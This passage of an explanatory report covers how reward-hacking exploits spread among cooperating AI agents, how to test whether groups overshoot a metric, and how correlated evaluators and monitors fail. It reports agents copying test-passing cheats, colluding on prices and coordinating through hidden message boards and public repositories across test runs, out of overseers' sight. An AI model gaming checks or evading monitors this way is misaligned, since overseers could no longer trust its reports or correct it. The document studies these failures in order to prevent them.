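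Claude Opus 4.7 copied the file in this experiment, which looked like ordinary test equipment that a programmer might reuse, 84.9% of the time with ten examples. When the teammate instead used a bare command to end the test early, the rate fell to 18.6%. Exploits also spread as advice. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never copied the file from its teammate's code on a first attempt, but it used an exploit on 37% of problems when a trained model wrote the plan and both models could revise their work.

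Hu and colleagues then removed the original cheat and set up chains of agents, each of which learned from the passing submissions of the one before. Suppose a small share *x* of those submissions are exploits and the next agent looks at *k* of them. The chance that it sees one exploit is then about *kx*. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent uses an exploit after seeing exactly one, and let *u*₀ be the chance that it passes without an exploit after seeing none. The next agent produces exploits at a rate of about *kx*θ₁ and other passing submissions at a rate of about *u*₀, so the new share of exploits is roughly *x* multiplied by

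*R* = *k*θ₁/*u*₀.

A rare exploit becomes more common from one agent to the next if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. If *R* is exactly 1, the exploit stays about equally common, and what happens to it depends on effects that the approximation leaves out. The result assumes that agents see a random selection of earlier work and never invent the exploit themselves.

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents look at five submissions and have a 10% chance of using an exploit after seeing one. If they pass 80% of easy problems without an exploit, *R* is 0.625, and an initial exploit share of 2% falls to about 1.3% and then 0.8%. If they pass only 20% of hard problems without one, *R* is 2.5, and the share rises from 2% to about 5% and then 12%. Agents who see an exploit are equally likely to use it in both cases, but exploits make up a larger share on hard problems because fewer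 honest solutions pass.

The formula applies only while exploits are rare, so a value below 1 doesn't guarantee safety if many agents start cheating at once. Chance also matters, because a small group may lose an exploit by luck that a large group would almost certainly pass on. If each attempt has a 3% chance of producing an exploit, 20 attempts will produce none about 54% of the time, but 100 attempts only about 5% of the time.

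The measurements fit the theory reasonably well. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, *R* was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the exploit came with comments justifying it, and below 1 when it did not. Further along the chains, these justifications became more common and, according to a language-model judge, more persuasive, and the share of exploits rose sharply. On the full problem set, which included easier problems, *R* was below 1 and the exploits declined.

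Hu and colleagues also tested dilution by adding genuine solutions to the candidates for sharing. They predicted that exploits would stop multiplying when these additions made up about 53% of the candidates. With no additions the exploits multiplied, at 36% they persisted, and at 53% and 69% they declined. A checker can have the same effect if it accepts exploits less often than other passing work. With *R* at 3.4, it would have to accept exploits less than about 29% as often to stop them from multiplying.

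This is worrying for groups near the limit of a metric's valid range. If honest improvements become harder to find there, *u*₀ falls and *R* rises, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat than before. The DeepMind case fits this pattern, since the exploit appeared after the agents had solved the more manageable problems. However, Hu and colleagues didn't test what happens as a group gradually approaches a limit, and they deliberately trained the first cheat.

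### Why agents copy an exploit

An agent that sees a teammate's exploit learns a method that works and also gets a sign that others approve of it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tried to separate these influences in 17 experiments whose plans he had published or recorded in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass this test only by breaking an explicit rule, but it could also stop and report the problem.

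Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't receive it. Belonging to a team made little difference until the agents knew what the metric would reward or saw someone exploit it.

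Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents were almost as likely to copy a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. In that comparison, 72 of 84 copied it, while all 84 copied one presented as a teammate's. Much of the influence therefore seems to come from seeing a method that works. A rival with access to the same record might copy it too, although Vaid didn't test this by varying the payoffs.

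Approval still mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents can still learn an exploit after it has been rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 also resisted in a separate experiment, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An exploit can therefore spread to almost every agent or to none, depending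 on the model and the task.

Vaid's results may also explain why DeepMind's objectors had so little effect. After a warning from an honest agent, only 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it had. DeepMind's library had accepted the false proofs before anyone could object.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately pooled their research on how a test scored them. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, in part because some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the others. But *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the group unless they were already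 looking for ways to cheat. The incident may therefore show agents with similar intentions finding one another more than agents leading others to cheat.

### What else could explain the results

Cooperation was rarely the only difference between the groups in these studies and whatever the researchers compared them with.

| Study | Comparison | Did agents share a payoff? | Other important differences |
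|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A single agent | They worked towards one joint result | The group divided the work into roles |
| Anthropic, flaw search | Independent agents | They had identical instructions and a joint total | The group used more tokens and could search anywhere |
| DeepMind, conjectures | No separate group | No, the first to submit claimed the problem | The library published every accepted proof |
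| Hu and colleagues | Agents without a teammate trained to cheat | No, each submission passed or failed separately | The researchers trained the first cheat |
| Vaid | The same model alone or with a different record | No, each submission passed or failed separately | The researchers planted most of the first cheats |

A group often uses more computing power than the agents it is compared with. Anthropic's cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens as the independent ones. Shen and colleagues gave the single agent extra iterations in the software tasks, which should reduce this problem, but a consultancy of many agents exchanging emails will usually still do more work than one agent writing one proposal. More work gives agents more chances to find an exploit, even if they never help one another. Whether the danger comes from cooperation or computing power matters when choosing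 a remedy, though it may not matter to someone deciding whether to deploy a group. If the danger comes from computing power, a cap on total work would help, whereas making the agents compete might not.

Shen and colleagues' results in particular are hard to interpret because their agents had divided roles. If agents neglect ethics because each sees only part of the task, a competing company that divides its work the same way should do so too, as might a single agent that worked through isolated steps and forgot the original brief. An experiment could test this by keeping the roles and changing only the payoffs, or by keeping the payoffs and letting every agent see the whole task.

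The agents in most of these groups also ran the same model, so a shared habit can look like the result of cooperation even if each copy made the same mistake independently. This objection applies less to Hu and colleagues' direct experiments, where exploits passed from small open models to larger ones from other companies. An exploit can therefore spread without a common model, but models differ so much that it is risky to predict one group's behaviour from another's.

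None of the studies ran the same agents with shared payoffs and then with conflicting ones. Shen and colleagues deliberately left out competing agents because cooperative systems are more common in practice. The formula for *R* suggests that rivalry could raise or lower it. Rivals who hide their methods reduce *k*, the number of earlier submissions that others can learn from, and an exploit can't spread by copying if *k* is zero. But a race to be first might make agents more willing to use an exploit they have seen, which would raise θ₁. Sabotage could lower *u*₀ by making honest success rarer. Only a comparison that changes nothing but the payoffs could show which of these effects are larger.

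## How to test whether cooperation makes a group overshoot

To test whether cooperation makes a group overshoot, you need to find the metric's limit and then run the same agents with and without a shared payoff. Suppose a company wants to test AI agents that answer customer support requests. The metric is the number of tickets each agent closes a day, and the goal is to solve customers' problems. As a held-out measure, the company phones a random sample of customers a week later and asks whether their problem is solved. The agents never see the answers and aren't rewarded for them.

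### Find the limit first

The company first raises the metric in steps, for example by telling agents to close 5, 10 and then 15 tickets a day, and phones customers at each step to check whether their problems were solved. The limit is the number of closed tickets at which solved problems peak. The company has to go past the peak to find it, so this should be a small trial in which mistakes are easy to fix.

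Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did something similar with language models. Because human judgments are expensive to collect, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores. The smaller model's score was the metric, and the gold score was the held-out measure. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

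Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*). For reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself, it followed *d*(α − β log *d*). A larger α means greater early gains, and a larger β means they fade sooner. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at *d* = α/(2β) for the first and *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for the second.

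They proposed the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because *d* rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the metric.

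The two methods needed very different distances to make the same progress, so Gao and colleagues advise against using distance to compare them. The methods looked more alike when plotted against the metric, but reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score. The limit can therefore depend on how agents raise the metric. The company should plot solved problems against closed tickets separately for each kind of group, since a group that learns to close tickets without solving the problems will have a lower curve.

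Later work has mostly supported these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and selected from up to 8,192 answers. Their theory explains why the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. They found that its peak grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the smaller model. If the gain followed this formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow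 growth.

The true reward may also have no peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect rewards in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of their experiments.

If there is a peak, the highest of a set of noisy measurements usually overstates its height. The company can reduce this error by using half of the tasks to choose the limit and the other half to measure the goal at that limit.

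### Run four versions of the group

The company then runs the same agents on the same kinds of tickets under four conditions, one for each combination of payoff and communication. With a shared payoff, every agent's reward depends on the group's total. With rival payoffs, only the agent that closes the most tickets gets a reward. Communication is either open, with a forum and a shared record of past work, or closed.

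| | Open communication | Closed communication |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payoff | Agents want the same total and can pool their methods | Agents want the same total but must each find their own methods |
| Rival payoffs | Agents gain by beating one another but can copy or collude | Agents gain by beating one another and can't see one another's methods |

Comparing the two open groups isolates the effect of payoffs when findings circulate, and comparing the two closed groups isolates it when they don't. Similarly, comparing the two groups with a shared payoff isolates the effect of communication among teammates, and comparing the two rival groups isolates it among competitors. If the company ran only the top-left and bottom-right groups, it could measure how much further cooperators go, but it couldn't tell whether the payoffs or the communication caused the difference.

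The test should use the same kind of rivalry the company would use, because agents competing for a prize behave differently from agents using up a shared resource. Every group should have the same total reward and otherwise identical instructions, since one extra sentence changed how often Vaid's agents cheated.

Moving from a shared payoff to a prize also combines two changes, removing the agents' common interest and adding a conflict between them. A fifth group, in which each agent earns a reward for its own tickets regardless of what the others do, would separate the effects of these changes.

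Huynh and colleagues found that some language models understand their payoffs but don't act on them. So before the main test, the company should check that agents change their behaviour when the payoff changes.

### Give every group the same compute

A group that does more work will usually push the metric further however it is rewarded, so all four groups need the same compute. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) shows how easily extra work can be mistaken for a benefit of teamwork. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on 134 simulated household tasks. Every agent ran the same small model. The team and the single agent used the same total number of model calls to improve their instructions by trial and error.

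The team then completed 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The team would have looked clearly successful if compared with an agent with unimproved instructions, which completed 65.7%. Even when Dylan and colleagues gave the team two to three times as many calls for improving its instructions, it only tied with the single agent.

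By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the team being anywhere from 4 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so they don't prove that teams are useless. They also come from one 7-billion-parameter model with a single run per condition, and they measure task success rather than overshoot.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found a similar problem when auditing nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single agent that answered once. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single agent could draw several answers.

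Researchers also need to decide what to match. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists thinking tokens, total tokens, cost, time, the number of independent attempts and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched thinking tokens and found that single agents did at least as well as teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) matched overall compute budgets and found that multi-agent systems were more efficient, especially on harder tasks. The two studies may also disagree because they used different tasks and teams.

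For the support agents, it would be sensible to cap total tokens. Each group should have the same cap, but the company shouldn't force a group to use all of it. Rivals may waste tokens on sabotage, and teammates may leave work to one another. Both can limit overshoot, and the test is meant to detect these effects. The company can compare the groups at the end and also when they have used equal numbers of tokens. If the cooperating group has overshot further without using more tokens, extra compute can't explain the difference.

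### Record more than the final score

For each group, the company should record the overshoot, the fall in the goal from its peak, and the time and compute the group took to reach the limit. One group can take less time but more compute than another, as happened in the model of a shared search. If a group never reaches the limit, the company should record that instead of leaving the group out, since the average would otherwise cover only the faster groups.

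Karwowski and colleagues measure the fall on a scale where 0 is the worst possible result on the goal and 1 is the best. This scale makes tasks with different units comparable.

Suppose the first stage shows that an agent that closes *M* tickets a day solves *M* − *M*²/40 problems. The share of closed tickets that are solved is then 1 − *M*/40, which falls by 2.5 percentage points with each extra ticket. The slope of the goal, 1 − *M*/20, reaches zero at *M* = 20, where an agent solves 10 problems a day. The curve has the same shape as the one for best-of-*n*, but its horizontal axis is the metric instead of the distance from the original model.

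These are invented results for the four groups:

| Group | Tickets closed (*M*) | Overshoot | Problems solved | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared payoff, open | 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Shared payoff, closed | 18 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Rival payoffs, open | 24 | 4 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Rival payoffs, closed | 16 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 |

The cooperators in the first row close nearly twice as many tickets as the competitors in the last row but solve about a fifth fewer problems, so a manager who looked only at tickets closed would choose the wrong group.

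The held-out measure isn't enough on its own either. Both rival groups solve 9.6 problems, but one has passed the limit and the other has stopped short of it. More effort would help the second group and make the first one worse.

The cooperators close 14 more tickets than the competitors. Letting rivals communicate adds 8 tickets, and sharing the payoff among agents who can't communicate adds 2. The other 4 appear only when agents both communicate and share the payoff. In this example, communication matters more than payoffs, so making the agents compete while they can still read one another's notes would leave them above the limit. A real test could also show competitors overshooting further than cooperators. If a large prize drove rivals who can't communicate to close 35 tickets, they would solve only about 4.4 problems and overshoot further than the cooperators here.

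### How the test can mislead

A group of 25 agents provides one observation of how far such a group overshoots, not 25, because copies of one model behave too similarly to count separately. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, 25 agents provide as much information as 25/(1 + 24 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 independent agents.

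The company therefore needs to repeat each condition with many groups. A common rule of thumb for comparing two conditions is to use 16(σ/δ)² groups per condition, where σ is the standard deviation between groups and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If σ is 5 tickets, about a dozen groups per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of 6. Detecting the 4-ticket effect that depends on both factors together would take about 50 groups per condition, because that estimate combines the errors from all four conditions.

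Separate runs may not be independent. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. He also describes how OpenAI unknowingly cleared its agents' hidden message board, and the agents later set it up again. The company should wipe shared files and accounts between runs and check that its closed groups had no way to communicate.

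The test can also fail if the held-out measure leaks. If the support agents learn which customers will get a call, they can solve those customers' problems and neglect the rest. Cooperating agents are more likely to find out who will be called and tell each other, so a leak could hide overshoot in the group where the company most expects it. The company should draw the sample after the agents finish and keep the results out of any record they can read.

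An AI judge may share the agents' blind spots even if nothing leaks. Shen and colleagues checked their language-model grader against ratings of 74 proposals by people who didn't know which ones came from organisations. The correlation was 0.57, which would make it hard to locate a peak precisely. In the support example, 18 and 22 tickets both give 9.9 solved problems, only 1% below the peak, so reporting the limit as a range would be more honest.

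A test that ends too soon can miss overshoot. If the tokens ran out when the cooperators had reached 18 tickets and the competitors 10, neither group would have overshot, and the cooperators would have solved more problems. The company could conclude only that it saw no overshoot up to 18 tickets. It should continue the test until the number of solved problems clearly falls or the metric stops rising, even though in normal use it would want to stop when solved problems peak.

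Finally, agents in the rival condition may collude, as Anthropic's pricing agents did. The main comparison should still count every group in the condition it started in, because a company that introduces rival payoffs will also get any collusion that follows. Excluding the groups that colluded would make rivalry look better at limiting overshoot than it is. The company can report separately how often rivals colluded and how far the groups that didn't collude overshot.

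### The closest published evaluations

Few evaluations resemble this design. Anderson writes that the system cards AI companies publish with new models contain almost no multi-agent tests. His exceptions are Vending Bench Arena, a business competition between agents, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's pricing game and its search for software flaws together come closest to filling the four cells. But they were different tasks, so comparing them can't show the effect of changing only the payoffs.

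*COOP²* (2026) compares agents who work independently, follow a leader or take turns discussing their plans, in teams of three and six. It records their scores, messages and time, so it is a useful model for the communication half of the test, but it doesn't vary payoffs. *Colosseum* (2026) adds a secret channel between agents in a cooperative system to see whether they collude without being told to. It also calculates how much each agent contributes to the joint reward, which could help detect collusion among rivals.

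Anthropic's flaw search could become a full test with a few changes. The metric would be the number of flaws that agents submit, and the goal would be the number of valid flaws minus a penalty for the effort of checking false ones. Four groups of agents would be free to search the same code with the same number of tokens. Two groups would share one reward and two would compete for a prize, with and without the forum in each case. The arbiter's decisions to accept or reject flaws could serve as the held-out measure, as long as the agents never saw them.

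## How to choose diversity that slows the group

If a test shows that a cooperating group overshoots, making its members less alike may seem an obvious remedy. But some kinds of diversity slow a group down, and others help it push the metric further. The company with the customer support agents could vary four things:

- Methods: one agent writes standard replies, another phones customers and a third searches old tickets. The group finds more ways to close tickets, including ways that don't solve anyone's problem.
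- Objectives: some agents earn rewards for closing tickets and others for reducing repeat calls. Their efforts pull in different directions, so the number of closed tickets rises less.
- Information: one agent reads complaints from customers whose tickets the group has closed, so it can notice when problems are going unsolved.
- Evaluators: several people or programs check each closed ticket before it counts. An exploit that fools one of them may not fool the others.

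Diversity of methods usually speeds a group up, as it did in the shared-search model. The other kinds of diversity can slow it, but only if the agents actually differ in those ways.

### How alike current agents are

Of 30 Anthropic agents, 18 chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to one another, but agents with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

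All of those agents were Claude models, and mixing models from different developers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

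High accuracy can make models look more alike than they are, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by subtracting the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They still found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy.

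The similarity extends to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

More recent models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These results come from fixed questions, so they don't prove that agents from different developers would find the same exploits. They are more direct evidence about evaluators, which do a similar job to the judges in the experiment.

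### What three evaluators can catch

Suppose a ticket counts only if three evaluators all accept it, and each evaluator misses a given exploit with probability 0.2. If they err independently, all three miss it with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If they are identical, the probability is 0.2, and the extra two evaluators add nothing. If they behave identically half the time and independently otherwise, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104. That is 13 times the probability for independent evaluators, so even partial similarity removes much of the protection.

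Agents that share their findings need only one exploit that works. If the group tries *m* different exploits and each gets past all three evaluators with probability *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*, assuming the exploits succeed or fail independently of one another.

| Evaluators | 1 exploit | 5 exploits | 20 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 3.9% | 15% |
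| Identical half the time | 10.4% | 42% | 89% |
| Always identical | 20% | 67% | 99% |

Agents with varied methods will try more exploits, which moves the group to the right in this table, while varied evaluators move it up. A company that diversifies its agents but keeps three similar evaluators may therefore make overshoot more likely.

The voting rule also matters. If two acceptances out of three are enough, even independent evaluators let an exploit through with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Relaxing the rule from unanimity to a majority is therefore as harmful here as making the evaluators identical half the time. But unanimity blocks more genuine solutions. If each evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of them, three independent evaluators will reject 27% under unanimity and about 3% under majority voting.

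The correlations between pairs of evaluators aren't enough to calculate how likely the whole group is to miss an exploit. In the example where evaluators are identical half the time, any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. Three evaluators with that correlation and the same individual miss rates could all miss an exploit with any probability from 0.04 to 0.12, depending on how often their shared mistakes involve all three rather than just two.

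Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. He tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), but the result supports his advice to count joint failures directly.

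### How much a larger panel adds

The formula that made 25 similar agents worth about two independent ones also applies to a panel that averages its judgments. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide how one sentence relates to another. He counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

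Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. When Kohli's judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel did not beat its best member by more than 0.2 percentage points on any of three datasets. Human annotators were more independent, with effective numbers from 4.0 to 5.8.

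Some ways of varying a panel are nearly useless. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, judges with different prompt styles were no less correlated than judges with the same style. Adding a copy of a judge trained from a different random seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch, but switching developers may not be enough. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different developers and at 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

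Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The errors of the leading models and of small models that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A different evaluator is therefore worth adding only if its independence makes up for its mistakes.

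### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested evaluator diversity most thoroughly with reward models. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that an answer exploiting one will get a low score from another.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added ensembles to the experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" model in place of people. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. They then used the combined score to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The gold score never fell with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, but it fell with the plain average when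 the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced the fall, but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic, perhaps because they used real human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. They built some ensembles of reward models from language models pretrained separately, and others from copies of a single language model, each trained as a reward model with a different seed. The separately pretrained ensembles did better. When the reward models were used to choose summaries, an automatic judge preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one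 90% of the time with a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble of copies and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Even in the separately trained ensembles, all the models rewarded some of the same exploits. About 8% of answers in the human preference data for an assistant were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

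An ensemble protects against an exploit only if its members disagree about it. The reward models disagreed more about unfamiliar answers than about ordinary ones, but some exploits survived because every model extrapolated from its training data in the same wrong way. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, so every model could learn that longer is better, but none had seen enough very long summaries to learn where this stops being true. Training then pushed the summaries into that range, where all the models made the same mistake. This is extremal Goodhart in every evaluator at once, so an ensemble can fail beyond the limit, where a group most needs it.

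Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in mathematical form. In a simple version of their model, a judge's score is the true quality plus an error *c* that all judges share and an error *u* of its own. For *J* judges, the variance of the average error is

Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*,

while the average disagreement between judges is

((*J* − 1)/*J*) × Var(*u*).

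Adding judges reduces only the part of the first expression that comes from individual errors. The shared error does not appear in the second expression, so judges can agree closely and all be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone, because a mistake that every judge makes looks exactly like a real difference in quality. Penalising disagreement, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore can't remove the shared error.

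If both variances are 1, the variance of the error is 2 with one judge, 1.25 with four and 1.01 with 100. When a group picks the top-scoring answer out of *K*, and extreme errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, that answer's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *v* is the variance of the error. For 250 answers, this bound is 4.7 with one judge and 3.7 with four, and it stays above 3.3 however many judges the company adds.

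Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. The panel picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this is weak evidence about more capable groups. But Kohli also found that better voting methods recovered little of what his panel lost through shared errors.

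Choosing evaluators from different families didn't prevent the failure in another experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school maths, using the average score from four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy improved and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, just as it had with one evaluator. The model had learned to write formulaic assurances that its answer was correct, and most of the evaluators accepted them. One evaluator was the model in training, which may have made the panel easier to exploit.

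A little ground truth helped more. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answer in 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable. At 1%, accuracy declined slightly but didn't collapse. The support company may therefore be better off spending money on phoning a few customers than on another language model to read every ticket.

### Information that the group ignores

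An agent that notices the group moving away from its goal can slow it only if the others listen. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists developed to study human groups. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the right one.

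Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic compares the result to human discussions, in which people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once a consensus has formed.

Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter would make them easier to mislead. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to make decisions using four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, but Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

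The agents in the hidden-profile tasks were trying to find the right answer, but a support agent rewarded for closing tickets has an incentive to withhold complaints. Splitting information among agents can also do harm. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, agents who saw only part of the work neglected its ethics, possibly because of the split.

Appointing one agent as the official objector may achieve little. The consultancies left objections out of later emails, and DeepMind's objectors couldn't reopen problems that cheaters had claimed. An assigned objector might have even less influence than those agents, who objected without being told to, because its colleagues would know it had to object to any plan. None of these experiments tested this. Information about the goal is more likely to slow the group if it goes directly to someone who cares about the goal and can act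 on it.

### Objectives that pull apart

Giving agents different objectives directly reduces the group's total push on the metric. In the adding model, at least eight of 25 agents had to push the metric down to keep the group within its limit of 10. If the company instead gave some agents a target unrelated to the metric, it would have to reassign 15. Opposing agents slow the group with fewer reassignments, but they also bring the sabotage and wasted effort that agents with conflicting orders produced in Anthropic's experiment. Agents with unrelated targets have less reason to fight, although 15 agents sharing one new target could overshoot it.

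A better choice is an objective that rises with the metric inside the valid range and falls only beyond the limit. In the earlier support example, solved problems rise until an agent closes 20 tickets a day and then fall. Agents rewarded for solved problems would help their colleagues reach 20 tickets and resist any further increase. To reward these agents, the company would have to measure solved problems, and agents could exploit that second metric too, so the company would still need a separate held-out measure.

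Agents can also negotiate away their differences, as Anthropic's agents did when they held a tournament and the losers dropped their instructions. If the support agents make a similar deal, they will all pursue the same set of objectives even though the company assigned two.

### What to vary first

Varying the evaluators is the best first step, because it doesn't help agents find exploits or give them a reason to fight. The company should start by adding a check that works differently from the existing ones, such as asking customers whether the fix worked. After that, it can give someone outside the group access to complaints. If the group still overshoots, the company can try giving the agents different objectives. It should wait to add more variety in methods until the evaluators can catch the additional exploits this will produce.

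To check that its evaluators differ, the company needs to have each one separately judge a set of tickets for which people have established the truth. Suppose the set contains 100 known exploits and each of three evaluators misses 20. If their errors are independent, about one exploit should get past all three. If ten do, the evaluators are behaving as though they were identical half the time.

If none of *n* exploits gets through, their true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for a set of 100. Showing that the rate is below 0.8% would take about 375 exploits.

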